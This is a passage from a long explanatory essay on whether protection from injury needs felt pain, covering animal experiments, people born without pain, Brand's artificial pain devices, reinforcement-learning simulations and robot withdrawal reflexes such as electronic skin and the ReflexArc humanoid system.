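Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, tested whether the brainstem can learn this way. They put liquids directly into the mouths of decerebrate rats and watched whether the animals swallowed or rejected them. The rats made the same movements as intact ones, so they were still protected against tastes that rats reject from birth. The researchers then repeatedly gave both groups a new taste followed by lithium chloride, which causes illness. The intact rats learned to reject the taste, but the decerebrate rats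 kept swallowing it.

When hungry, the same rats swallowed a liquid that they had rejected when full. Their brainstems could therefore adjust a protective reflex to the body's present state, though not to what had happened after an earlier meal.

The experiment doesn't show which step failed. The rats may have been unable to connect a taste with a later illness, or the illness may not have affected them in the way needed for this learning. Either way, the missing signal isn't ordinary pain, since a bad meal can cause sickness without pain.

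Grill and Norgren found, in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, that decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom. Rats that had kept the thalamus rejected every taste, including ones that intact rats swallow. Keeping more of the brain evidently doesn't always protect an animal better. A rat that rejects all food is safe from poison but will starve unless someone feeds it by tube.

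### Injured joints that keep carrying weight

Someone who sprains an ankle limps for days, and the limp keeps weight off the torn ligament while it heals. A withdrawal reflex is over within about a second, so it can't protect the ligament during that time.

In 1868 the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot described patients whose joints swelled and crumbled after a spinal cord disease, usually caused by syphilis, damaged their sensory pathways. Diabetes is now the most common cause of this joint damage because it can destroy the nerves of the feet. A typical case starts with a small fracture or a torn ligament. The person notices some swelling but keeps walking, each step does a little more damage, and within months the arch of the foot may collapse.

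Experiments on dogs suggest that injury and lost sensation are especially harmful together. In 1985 Brian O'Connor, Kenneth Brandt and a colleague removed the clusters of sensory nerve cells that serve one hind leg, then cut a ligament that stabilises the knee. The cartilage broke down within weeks, much faster than in dogs that had lost only the ligament. Losing sensation without the ligament injury didn't have this effect.

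In 1993 O'Connor's group waited a year after cutting the ligament before removing the sensory cells. This time the knee didn't break down rapidly. The researchers suggested that the dogs had learned during the year of normal sensation to move in a way that spared the unstable knee, and could keep doing so afterwards. If so, sensation matters most in the period just after an injury.

The operation removed touch and the sense of joint position along with nociception, so the dogs lost their reflexes, their coordination and any pain in the leg. The protection of a normal knee therefore can't be credited to pain alone. In people, repeated loading may not be the only cause of joint damage. Some researchers think that nerve damage also weakens bone by increasing blood flow to it.

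### Carbon monoxide and radiation

The body has no nociceptors that detect carbon monoxide at the levels that kill people. The gas binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, about 230 times as strongly as oxygen does. When the two have reached a balance,

(haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide) / (haemoglobin carrying oxygen) = 230 × (pressure of carbon monoxide) / (pressure of oxygen)

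If the air is 0.1% carbon monoxide, the pressure of carbon monoxide in the lungs is about 0.7 millimetres of mercury, compared with about 100 for oxygen. After some hours, about 1.6 times as much haemoglobin carries carbon monoxide as carries oxygen. That is more than 60% of the haemoglobin, which is often fatal. The sensors that make people gasp for air don't help much, because they respond mainly to carbon dioxide and to oxygen dissolved in the blood, and carbon monoxide changes neither very much.

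Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler may cause a headache and nausea, but these symptoms don't show the victim that the boiler is the cause. The gas also causes confusion and weakness, which make escape harder. As with Goltz's frog, the harm impairs the system that would have to respond to it.

Ionising radiation is even harder to notice. A whole-body dose of about 4 joules per kilogram kills roughly half of untreated people. Warming a kilogram of body tissue by 1°C takes about 3,500 joules, so this dose warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree. The radiation damages the body by breaking molecules, especially DNA, and much of the resulting illness appears days or weeks later.

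People who feel pain normally are no safer from these two dangers than anyone else. They need a detector outside the body.

### People born unable to feel pain

People who have never felt pain have many more injuries than other people, which suggests that pain adds much to the protection reflexes give. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children and teenagers from three related groups of families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere. All six had bitten their lips or tongue badly in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had fractures or bone infections, which adults discovered only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers began their search after hearing of a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he turned 14, after jumping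 off a roof.

Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall's *The Challenge of Pain* describes a Canadian woman, Miss C., who had similar injuries. As a child she bit off the tip of her tongue while chewing, and burned herself severely by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. Her worst problems were in her joints, because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep. The damage led to infections that killed her at 29.

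In the best-understood forms of the condition, the withdrawal reflex is missing along with the pain, so these cases are a poor test of how well reflexes protect people who feel no pain. The Pakistani children had mutations in *SCN9A*, the gene for a sodium channel that nociceptors need to signal. In another form, mutations in *NTRK1* prevent nociceptors from surviving early development. Without a signal from the nociceptors, the spinal cord can't trigger the reflex. Miss C.'s genes are unknown, but strong shocks and hot water didn't change her heart rate or blood pressure, which suggests that she lacked more than the feeling of pain.

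The injuries therefore show how much protection people lose when they lose nociception, the reflex, and felt pain all at once. A child with working reflexes but no pain might have avoided some of the burns and cuts, though probably not the joint damage. The *NTRK1* form also prevents sweating, so some affected children die of overheating, which is unrelated to pain.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case researchers published in 2019, may be closer to the missing test. A genetic change raises her level of anandamide, a natural compound that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She has felt little pain in her life and sometimes noticed a burn only by its smell. When she was in her sixties, doctors found that one of her hips had degenerated severely without hurting. Her nociceptors presumably still work, so her reflexes may be better than those of the Pakistani children. But anandamide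 acts in the skin and spinal cord as well as the brain, so it may have weakened her reflexes along with her pain.

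## Does the missing protection require felt pain?

People born unable to feel pain usually lack working nociceptors, so their injuries don't show whether protection requires the unpleasant experience or just the signal that normally causes it. A body that relies only on reflexes can't remember most threats, act before something touches it, rest an injury for weeks, or give up a goal that is damaging its tissue. Perhaps all of these separate abilities require felt pain, or perhaps any signal with the same effects on behaviour would be enough.

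### Remembering the stove

Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, gives the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits one burn, but most of the benefit comes from the child avoiding stoves afterwards. Seymour therefore treats pain mainly as a teaching signal. He borrows the idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a program can learn by trial and error from rewards and punishments.

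The learner has to work out which action to blame. If five actions in a row end in pain, any of them could have been the mistake. Reinforcement learning handles this by updating a prediction after every step instead of waiting for the outcome:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*h* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the harm the learner predicts in situation *s*, *s*′ is the next situation, *h* is any harm on the way there, and *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose a burn counts as 10, *α* is 0.5, and all predictions start at zero. The child sees a glowing ring, reaches for it and burns a finger, so the prediction for reaching rises to 5. The next time, moving from seeing the ring to reaching for it raises the prediction for the ring to 2.5, before the child is burned again. With more experience, the warning moves back to the earliest reliable sign of danger. In 2004 Seymour and colleagues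 found that brain activity followed this pattern as volunteers learned which sequences of cues came before a painful shock.

A short program can run this equation with *h* as an ordinary number, so the learning itself doesn't require anything unpleasant. Seymour distinguishes the teaching signal from nociception and asks whether that signal is also the pain people feel. The faster, simpler learning systems might use signals that never become conscious, but he thinks conscious pain must at least influence planning. He argues that even if conscious pain were only a by-product of brain activity, people would still avoid it when they had the choice. This argument doesn't quite work, because a pure by-product, like Huxley's steam whistle, has no effects, so the avoidance would come from the brain activity that produced the pain.

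### Two thousand simulated knees

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) measures how much a warning signal and a memory can protect an agent with no feelings built into it. The main simulation follows the knees of 2,000 floor layers from age 16 to 65. The best-paid work wears the cartilage, and a worn knee eventually can't bend far enough to kneel. Workers whose output falls below half the healthy level lose their jobs. Some knees wear faster than others, and a worker can learn how durable a knee is only by wearing it.

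Once a year, the agent divides its time among eight kinds of working day. It chooses the shares *a*ⱼ that maximise

Σ *a*ⱼ*y*ⱼ, subject to Σ *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ≤ 0.38

where *y*ⱼ is what each kind of work yields and *c*ⱼ is the strength of the warning signal the agent has recorded for it. The signal grows with the load on the knee and with the wear already there. The limit of 0.38 is based partly on the stress at which cartilage begins to fail. Work that the agent hasn't tried has a *c*ⱼ of zero, so the agent treats it as harmless.

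| What the agent does | Age when the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort, with no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Uses only the latest signal | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Uses the signal and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal without lasting memory adds only about one of the 4.4 extra years. When heavy work produces too strong a signal, the agent without lasting memory switches to something else. Once the signal stops, the agent treats heavy work as harmless again and returns to it. This happens 6.6 times in an average career, but never to the agent with memory. With both signal and memory, 69% of workers gain years and none lose any, although 23% produce less over their careers.

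Sparing the knee from the first day gives a longer career but less output than sensing and remembering, because the worker passes up well-paid work that the knee could still have done. It also requires knowing in advance which work is gentlest. Agents that Maass trained over many simulated careers learned much of this and worked to 59.2 without any signal. Adding the signal and memory to trained agents lengthened their careers by only 0.65 years and slightly reduced their output. Evidently, inherited or taught caution can replace much of what a warning signal does.

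In the floor-layer simulation the signal is only a limit, and a strong signal doesn't count against the agent's score. Maass tests whether such a penalty would help in another simulation, where each machine in a fleet has one kind of work that it can't tolerate and is destroyed by its third accident. Of the trained machines with a signal, a memory and a penalty for damage, 15% were destroyed. Without the signal 55% were destroyed, and without the memory 53%. Removing the penalty, which Maass compares to pain asymbolia, made no significant difference. Accidents already threatened a machine's future work, so avoiding them served its goal even without the penalty. The machine needed some goal that injury would interfere with, but that goal didn't have to be avoiding pain.

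The benefits depend heavily on the setting. When Maass capped how much kneeling anyone could do, workers with the signal and memory finished about a year earlier on average than workers without them, and 44% of those who had them lost years. Memory also took 34 months off a simulated care robot's 323 months of service, because the robot could already measure the strain of every task from its motors.

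These results are good evidence that remembering a threat doesn't require unpleasantness. They are weaker evidence about people because the simulated floor layer, unlike a person, can't raise its own limit or temporarily ignore it.

### Acting before contact

A person who ducks under a low branch avoids an injury before anything hurts. Morrison and colleagues describe neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that respond both when noxious heat touches a patch of the face and when a threatening object comes near that patch. Electrically stimulating a nearby region makes the eyes, lips and arms move as if to ward off a puff of air. In a related human reflex, stimulating a nerve in the arm makes the eyes blink. The blink is strongest when the hand is close to the face, and also depends on what the person expects.

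Some adjustments happen when the stimulus is too weak to excite nociceptors. Someone holding a cool drink may change hands after a while, although the glass isn't noxiously cold. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the nervous system predicts from experience that the hand will go numb, but they say that nobody has tested this.

Someone who thinks pain is necessary could reply that earlier pain taught the person what to predict, or that the prediction is itself unpleasant. Seymour notes that people can dread a painful event, such as a dental appointment, so much that they choose to have it sooner. But most people keep away from high-voltage cables without ever having touched one, because somebody warned them. Fear may make the warning more effective, though people follow many safety habits, such as turning a pan's handle away from the edge of the stove, without fear.

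### Resting an injury

In 1979 the British neuroscientist Patrick Wall argued that pain does more to promote healing than to prevent injury. Right after an injury, an animal may have to fight, flee or find help, and pain would get in the way. Later it needs to keep still while the tissue recovers. Wall therefore grouped pain with hunger and thirst, as an awareness of something the body needs, rather than with senses such as sight.

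A survey he published with Ronald Melzack and a colleague in 1982 fits this account. Of 138 alert patients in an emergency department, 51 had felt no pain when they were injured. For most of them, the pain started within an hour, too late to help them avoid the injury but early enough to make them rest.

Seymour gives lasting pain a similar role. It makes inessential activities less attractive, so the animal rests, and it makes relief a goal that the animal can learn to reach. Because the area around the wound is tender, the animal can also learn from a light knock to be careful with the wound.

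Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018) studied this search for relief in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*. Lasting pain generally interferes with attention, but a person in pain still has to learn what reduces it. According to Seymour, the background pain eased when people could control their relief and still had a lot to learn about it. This fits the idea that the brain adjusts pain to suit its use in controlling behaviour. It doesn't show that the feeling itself controls behaviour, since the same brain activity could produce both the feeling and the learning.

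Rest doesn't always need pain, since a plaster cast keeps a broken bone still whether or not it hurts. The foot surgeon David Armstrong and his colleagues studied diabetic patients with foot ulcers, most of whom had lost the sensation that would have made them limp. In 2003 they reported that patients with a removable protective boot wore it for only 28% of their daily activity. Two years later they compared the removable boot with the same boot wrapped so that patients couldn't easily take it off. Within 12 weeks, 52% of the patients with removable boots and 83% of those with wrapped boots had healed.

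The patients knew about their ulcers and had been given a way to protect them, but many needed protection that was hard to stop using. A wrapped boot provided this without causing pain. However, it protects only one part of the body, and someone else has to notice the injury and put the boot on.

### Paul Brand's artificial pain

The surgeon Paul Brand came to value pain by treating people with leprosy in India. Christianity Today reports that he concluded that most of the disease's open ulcers, blindness and missing fingers result from lost sensation. He later worked at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana, where he and a team of scientists and engineers tried to build a substitute for pain. In the Christianity Today interview *God’s Astounding Laws of Nature*, he said they worked specifically on the hand's pain system.

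The team made gloves and socks with sensors that measured pressure and heat. When either became dangerous, the system sent a warning to a part of the body that could still detect it. The early warnings were sounds, which patients heard through a device like a hearing aid. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an online essay that draws on Brand's memoir, explains that these warnings failed because stopping was inconvenient, continuing had an immediate benefit, and the damage would come later. A patient who was turning a screwdriver too hard could hear the alarm and keep turning.

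Brand's team then replaced the sounds with electric shocks to skin that still had feeling, such as the armpit. Patients switched the system off before doing something dangerous, then switched it on again. Brand concluded that a useful warning had to be unpleasant and impossible for the patient to switch off. The team eventually abandoned the project.

This is good evidence that telling people about damage often isn't enough to make them stop, but weaker evidence that the warning has to hurt. The shocks hurt but also failed, because patients could turn them off. Armstrong's wrapped boots, by contrast, didn't hurt, and patients couldn't easily take them off.

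| | Easy to switch off or remove | Hard to switch off or remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Painless** | Patients ignored Brand's alarms and often left off Armstrong's boots | Most patients with wrapped boots healed |
| **Unpleasant** | Patients switched off Brand's shocks | People usually respond to ordinary pain, but can endure it |

The comparison isn't perfect, because a boot physically protects the foot, while an alarm only works if the patient responds. Brand didn't test a painless warning that patients couldn't escape, and it might be impossible to make one for humans, because a sound loud and persistent enough to stop someone working would soon become unpleasant. The equipment was also expensive and fragile, so patients may have had good reasons not to trust it.

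Brand's patients had jobs to finish and could switch the warning off. An agent built to treat the warning as a fixed limit would have no reason to switch it off, and might not be able to. Brand's results show how hard it is to add a warning to a person who already has other motives, but not that every protective system has to feel pain.

Ordinary pain doesn't always make people protect themselves either. Some professional athletes end their careers by playing on with injuries. Seymour explains that the brain reduces pain when escaping from danger or gaining a large reward matters more. Reflex circuits branch off very early in the pathway, so the brain can suppress a reflex only by weakening the signal at or near its entry to the spinal cord, which also weakens the pain. This suppression is somewhat like Brand's switch, except that people can't use it at will.

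### Why wouldn't a painless flag do?

In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, Captain Yossarian asks why God couldn't have used a doorbell instead of pain to warn people. The biologist Richard Dawkins similarly asks in *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009) why the brain doesn't just raise a painless little red flag that means "don't do that again".

Dawkins said he had no decisive answer, but suggested that warnings might need to hurt because motives conflict. An animal may want food, sex or victory in a fight when it also needs to protect a wound. People can endure even severe pain for a cause, and they would probably override a painless warning far more easily. Natural selection would then favour animals whose warnings really hurt.

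That explains why a warning needs a high priority, but not why it must be unpleasant. A healthy person can't decide to stop their heart, and it doesn't need pain to keep beating. The withdrawal reflex can also work without pain. But neither mechanism is flexible enough for the role Dawkins has in mind. Someone with a trapped hand may have to cut it off to survive, so a fixed ban on injury would sometimes be fatal. The animal needs a deterrent that it can override for a good enough reason but can't turn off just because it is inconvenient.

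The online essay argues that only pain that hurts can play this role. In 2005, the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a mind that would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water because running was the best thing to do. The essay objects that the plan could be wrong. The water might not be there, and the mind might keep enjoying the run until it was crippled. Pain prevents this by tying every plan to the actual condition of the body.

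This is a strong argument for a damage signal that the planner can't edit. It doesn't show that the signal has to be unpleasant, because a gauge could serve the same purpose if the planner had to count its reading against a plan. According to the essay, the motivation itself is what pain feels like, so a signal that the planner had to count in every decision would already be pain. If so, Dawkins's painless flag is impossible, because any flag that worked well enough would be painful.

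This answer implies that very little is required for pain. Maass's simulated floor layer has a damage signal, remembers it, can't edit it, and has to take it into account in every decision, yet hardly anyone would say that a few rows of numbers were in pain. Someone who identifies pain with its effects can reply that the simulation lacks many of them. Human pain also captures attention, disrupts thought, changes mood and makes people seek help. But then they need to explain which of these effects turn a warning into an experience, and why protection would need those effects.

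Natural selection modifies nervous systems that already exist, so evolution may also have had no painless option. Even if pain protects humans very well, a differently built system might do without it. The essay accepts that some agents might not need pain that hurts, such as an amoeba with no real choices to make or a superintelligence that could plan every movement while allowing for all possible damage. It argues that humans plan too badly and have too much to learn in one lifetime to do without such pain.

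In 2011 Dawkins suggested that less intelligent animals might need more intense pain than humans do, because they need a stronger signal to learn the same lesson. This is speculation, and a strong signal needn't be a strong feeling. But if he is right, a cow or a pig could suffer more than a person from the same injury.

### Livestock that would mind less

The philosopher Adam Shriver proposed a way to reduce that suffering in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). He thought people were unlikely to stop eating meat from intensive farms soon, and argued that if they didn't, they should replace the animals with ones genetically engineered to find pain less unpleasant. The engineered animals would keep their nociceptors and reflexes, so they would still pull away from sharp edges and hot surfaces.

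Shriver drew on research into the anterior cingulate cortex and on experiments with genetically modified mice. One strain lacked two enzymes that help strengthen connections between neurons. These mice withdrew their paws normally but didn't become as sensitive as other mice after an injury. The reduced sensitivity might spare them some suffering, but on Seymour's account, tenderness after an injury also protects the wound.

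A practical objection is that the livestock would injure themselves more. Like Corder's mice with silenced amygdala neurons, they might keep their reflexes but linger on a noxiously hot or cold floor. However, rats with cingulate lesions still lifted and licked a sore paw, so livestock with a similar change might keep guarding their injuries.

Farming also changes how much each kind of protection matters. An animal in a small pen gains little from learning to avoid a place, because it has nowhere else to go. A farmer can remove sharp edges, check for wounds and treat them, as a carer does for someone who can't feel their feet. A chicken raised for meat typically lives for about six weeks, so slow joint damage has less time to develop than in a dairy cow, which may live for five years or more. But farmers often discover an injury because the animal limps, and they would have to inspect animals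 more carefully if injured ones didn't limp.

Critics have also objected on moral grounds. Animals on intensive farms suffer from fear, boredom and confinement as well as pain, and the change might relieve only the pain. It could also make people more comfortable with conditions they would otherwise want to end. These objections only partly undermine Shriver's argument, because he offers the change as an improvement for animals that people would farm anyway, not as a justification for farming them.

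Farmers would also need to know that the change had worked, and they couldn't tell just by watching what the animals avoid. A pig that walked back to the place where it was hurt might not mind the pain, or it might suffer as much as any other pig but have lost the ability to act on it.

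## How do robots with withdrawal reflexes work?

Engineers have built robots that pull away from damaging contact, and we can explain how they work without settling whether a machine can feel. In most robots, sensors send readings to a central computer. The computer uses a policy, a usually learned rule for choosing actions, to send commands to the motors. A withdrawal reflex adds a shorter route from the sensors to the motors, so the robot can respond to contact that appears dangerous without waiting for the policy.

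Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, modelled a soft skin full of artificial neurons. More neurons fire when an object presses deeper, faster or harder, and a program classifies the firing as no, light, moderate or severe "pain". The robot arm holds its position against a soft touch, retracts smoothly from light pain, and retracts faster and farther from moderate pain. If the pain is severe, the arm goes slack to avoid worsening the damage. Kuehn and Haddadin distinguish nociceptive signals from the experience of pain and study only the signals, so "robot pain" is their name for the program's classification of the firing. They describe human reflexes as movements caused by pain after a signal reaches the cortex, which leaves out the spinal reflex arc. This mistake doesn't affect the robot, because its movements follow from the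 firing by fixed rules.

### An electronic skin with a pain threshold

In December 2025, Yuyu Gao, Xinge Yu and their colleagues described an electronic skin for robots in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The skin triggers protective movements without central processing, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025).

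Pressure sensors in the electronic skin turn force into voltage spikes, which come faster as the force increases, much as they do in a nociceptor. The shape, height and duration of the spikes identify the sensor they came from, according to the technology site TechSpot. Whereas each nociceptor has its own fibre into the spinal cord, the electronic skin needs these labels because it merges its signals into a single channel, according to *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Yu's laboratory. The thesis gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object.

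An ordinary touch sends spikes to the robot's central processor. If the touch exceeds a set threshold, the signal goes straight to the motors instead. In one test, a robotic arm covered in the skin recoiled from excessive pressure, and a robotic face connected to it changed its expression. New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* reports a response time of milliseconds.

The researchers set the threshold by comparing the sensor readings with pressures that people usually find painful. This is a strange choice if the aim is to protect the robot, because a metal forearm can take far more pressure than a person's, while a delicate finger joint might take less. A human threshold makes more sense if the robot is supposed to react in ways that people around it will recognise.

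The robot can also detect damage to its skin. The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* reports that the skin sends a pulse every 75 to 150 seconds even when nothing is touching it. If a cut stops the pulse from one area, the robot can locate the damage, and someone can replace that patch, which attaches with magnets.

Human nociceptors send no such pulse. They rarely fire while the skin is safe, so neither a healthy foot at rest nor a foot that has lost its nociceptors to diabetes sends a warning. The pulse solves that problem, but a cut just after one pulse could go undetected for up to two and a half minutes.

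The skin senses only pressure, so a robot wearing it could rest its hand on a hot pan until the skin melted. Several contacts at once can confuse the system, according to The Debrief, perhaps because spikes from different sensors overlap in the shared channel. The skin covers only small areas so far. City University of Hong Kong says that either intense or persistent pressure can trigger the reflex. If the response to persistent pressure works reliably, it would protect against slow damage that human withdrawal reflexes mostly miss.

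The researchers' "active pain perception" is a pressure reading above a threshold. New Atlas reports that they don't claim to have produced emotional pain or any higher-level experience.

### Withdrawing without falling over

A threshold determines when a robot should pull away, but the robot also needs a suitable movement. On an arm fixed to a bench, a reflex can take over completely. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes a program that checks an arm's joint angles, speeds and outside forces a thousand times a second. When one of them passes a limit, the program takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to switch from the usual controller to one of five reflexes, such as freezing, retracting or going slack. The arm then waits for a person to push it with more than 10 newtons of force before it recovers and goes back to work.

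A humanoid robot can't switch off its policy during a withdrawal, because the policy also keeps it balanced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *ReflexArc* with a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Its policy updates 50 times a second and makes the robot copy recorded human movements.

Updates every 20 milliseconds are too slow for a collision. A signal from the skin can wait that long for the next update, and the force of an impact may peak within a few tens of milliseconds. The policy also tends to undo a withdrawal. It is trained to stay close to the planned movement and recover from shoves, so it treats a hand that suddenly pulls back as an error to correct.

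In ReflexArc, the reflex bypasses the policy:

1. Patches of pressure-sensitive fabric on the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and tops of the feet take readings 300 times a second. Each patch has 128 sensing points.
2. A program looks for a cluster of neighbouring points whose readings rise together, since vibration in the fabric is more spread out. Within 5 milliseconds of contact, it has worked out where the contact is and which way to withdraw.
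3. A solver calculates a new pose for the whole body in under 4 milliseconds.
4. The motors receive the command within 10 milliseconds of contact.

The human reflex takes about 90 milliseconds, largely because nerve fibres conduct so much more slowly than wires.

The solver searches for a pose that moves the struck point far enough away without swinging it sideways. It measures the retreat relative to the robot's centre of mass, so leaning the whole body back doesn't count. It penalizes moving a heavy part such as the torso more than moving a wrist. The supporting feet must stay in place, the joints must stay within their limits, and no part of the body may hit another.

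ReflexArc calculates each withdrawal from a model of the robot's body, so it doesn't need the early period of tuning that the spinal cord does. It can also take posture into account, which the human arm reflex didn't do in Eckert and Riley's tests.

The detector serves a similar purpose to a nociceptor, but nociceptors have high thresholds, while ReflexArc has to respond to the first faint reading. Waiting two or three more readings for a clear one would take another 7 to 10 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues call this detection "tactile startle" and don't describe it as pain. Responding this early probably makes the robot withdraw from some harmless contacts, but the researchers don't report how often this happens.

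### Keeping the policy from cancelling the reflex

ReflexArc subtracts the reflex from the joint angles that the policy receives, then adds it to the policy's commands:

*s̃* = *s* − Δ*q*

*a* = *π*(*s̃*) + Δ*q*

Here *s* is the measured state of the joints, Δ*q* is the change the reflex makes, *π* is the policy and *a* is the command sent to the motors.

Suppose the task requires the elbow to be at 40° and the reflex bends it by another 30°, so the sensors measure 70°. An ordinary policy would correct the 30° error by pushing the elbow back towards the obstacle. In ReflexArc, the policy receives a reading of 40° and commands 40°, and the system adds 30° before the command reaches the motor. The elbow stays at 70° while the policy continues the task.

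This wasn't enough by itself, because a reflex also changes the robot's later movement, and policies still learned to compensate in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues added a penalty during training for any difference between the policy's output and what it would have been without a reflex. They also triggered reflexes throughout training so that the policy learned to keep the robot balanced, and rewarded it when the robot walked away from the obstacle in a humanlike way in the few seconds after a reflex.

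Wang and colleagues compare this longer retreat to how people respond when the signal reaches the brain, after the spinal reflex. Sometimes the right response is to move forwards. Someone who catches a foot on a step pulls it back and then lifts it over the step. The robot learned to do the same without cameras, using only the patches on its feet.

The design leaves out most of what descending control does. A cook holding a scalding dish can suppress a withdrawal for a good reason, but training discourages this policy from opposing any reflex. A robot built this way couldn't easily suppress its reflex to a knock to avoid spilling a drink.

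### Does a delay of 20 milliseconds matter?

To test how much the reflex's speed matters, Wang and colleagues had the robot swing its arm down onto a box, with the reflex either immediate or delayed by 20 milliseconds. Compared with the delayed reflex, the immediate one lowered the first force peak by 34.1%, from 21.64 newtons to 14.25, and lowered the impulse (the force added up over the duration of the contact) from 0.2632 newton-seconds to 0.1225.

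The delay is the longest wait for a policy that updates 50 times a second. If contact came at a random moment, the wait would average only 10 milliseconds, plus the time the policy takes to calculate. But sending a reflex through a policy can also weaken the movement. When the team used a large general-purpose policy, the robot withdrew gradually because that policy's training favoured smooth motion.

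It is surprising that a reflex can lower the first peak, because Škerlj and Haddadin write that the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a collision depend on the robot's structure and inertia, and that feedback control can't reduce the initial peak. Their paper and the one by Wang and colleagues may be about different kinds of collision. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a soft layer delayed the peak to a few tens of milliseconds, so a soft covering may protect a robot partly by giving a 10-millisecond reflex time to work. A bare metal arm hitting a hard surface would probably reach its peak too soon for the reflex to help.

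### What happens when parts of ReflexArc are missing?

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the table, "withdrawal held" is the struck point's average distance from its starting position between 0.2 and 1 second after contact.

| Version | Withdrawal held | Impulse in first 100 ms | Trials survived | Hit the same obstacle again | Moved at least 1.5 m in 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
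| Full system | 11.06 cm | 3.42 N s | 99.2% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| No reflexes during training | 5.65 cm | 4.34 N s | 82.0% | 90.9% | 8.9% |
| Reflex not hidden from the policy | 6.74 cm | 4.22 N s | 99.2% | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| No training to retreat | 7.03 cm | 3.63 N s | 77.3% | 88.0% | 6.8% |
| Copies a set retreat movement | 10.89 cm | 4.91 N s | 96.1% | 63.3% | 14.1% |

Hiding the reflex made a difference that can't be seen from the outcome alone. The version that didn't hide it survived just as often as the full system and was about as good at getting away, but its policy worked against the reflex. The struck part kept little more than half the withdrawal, and the impulse was about a quarter larger.

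Without training to retreat, the robot at first withdrew almost as fast as the full system, but then stayed near the obstacle and usually hit it again. Wang and colleagues describe its local withdrawal as intact, although the robot maintained 4 centimetres less withdrawal than the full system.

Even the full system hit the same obstacle again in 59.4% of trials. It can reduce the force of a collision and often walk away afterwards, but Wang and colleagues describe no way for it to store the obstacle's location. They name limited coverage as the main limitation, because a blow to a part of the body without a patch triggers no reflex.

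### Which withdrawal do people prefer?

People who work beside a robot also have to understand its reflexes. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) compares three ways for a robot arm to withdraw from a touch. The arm, a six-jointed UR10e, is covered with ten air-filled pads. A program reads the pads about 25 times a second, so up to 40 milliseconds can pass before it registers a contact. This makes the arm too slow to do what ReflexArc does in the first moments of a collision.

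The program converts the rise in a pad's pressure into a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers call the "pain gain". One hectopascal is roughly the pressure under a centimetre of water.

| Rise in pressure | Pain gain |
|---|---|
| Below 6 hPa | 0 |
| 6 to 12 hPa | Rises from 0 to 0.35 |
| 12 to 20 hPa | Rises from 0.35 to 1 |
| 20 hPa or more | 1 |

Within each of the two rising ranges, the gain follows a slightly S-shaped curve:

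*σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(*x* − 0.5)))

Here *x* runs from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, and the program rescales the curve so that the ends meet. A rise of 9 hectopascals gives a gain of 0.175, and a rise of 16 gives 0.675.

The figure of 0.35 comes from a 2006 study of human arm reflexes by Serrao and colleagues. Stimuli at three times a volunteer's pain threshold bent the elbow by about 2.3°, and stimuli at four times the threshold bent it by 6.5°, so the first movement was about 35% of the second. At one and two times the threshold, the arm didn't measurably move, although by definition these stimuli were strong enough to hurt. The "pain gain" is therefore based on how far people moved rather than how much pain they felt.

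The arm used one of three rules:

- **Uniform:** any touch above 6 hectopascals moves the first four joints by the same amounts, 20°, 35°, 73° and 36.5°, which pulls the arm roughly towards its base.
- **Location-dependent:** the joints that move depend on where the touch is, following research on human reflexes, and the size of the movement depends on the pain gain.
- **Cartesian:** the touched pad moves directly away from the contact for half a second, at a speed that depends on the pain gain.

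The location-dependent rule copies the pattern of human withdrawal but not its size. For a hard press on the wrist, it calls for the elbow to bend by about 117°, compared with 6.5° in Serrao's volunteers.

Fifteen people tried all three rules, pressing pads with one finger at least ten times for each. They rated the uniform movement highest for likeability and for seeming human and alive. Its ratings were statistically significantly higher than the Cartesian rule's on all three scales, but significantly higher than the location-dependent rule's only for seeming human. When participants had to choose, the uniform movement also got the most votes for feeling safest, by a margin of seven. It led by only one or two votes for seeming natural and humanlike, which could easily be chance. A separate questionnaire on perceived safety found almost no difference between the rules.

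Babayeva and colleagues credit predictability, and several participants did say that the uniform movement was easy to learn. Some found the variety of the location-dependent rule lifelike, while others found it uncertain. In some postures, part of the arm moved towards the participant while another part withdrew.

The uniform movement may also be more like the human reflex than the researchers intended, since it resembles the pull towards the body in Eckert and Riley's tests. But Eckert and Riley only applied shocks to the index finger, so their tests don't show what happens when the stimulus is elsewhere on the arm.

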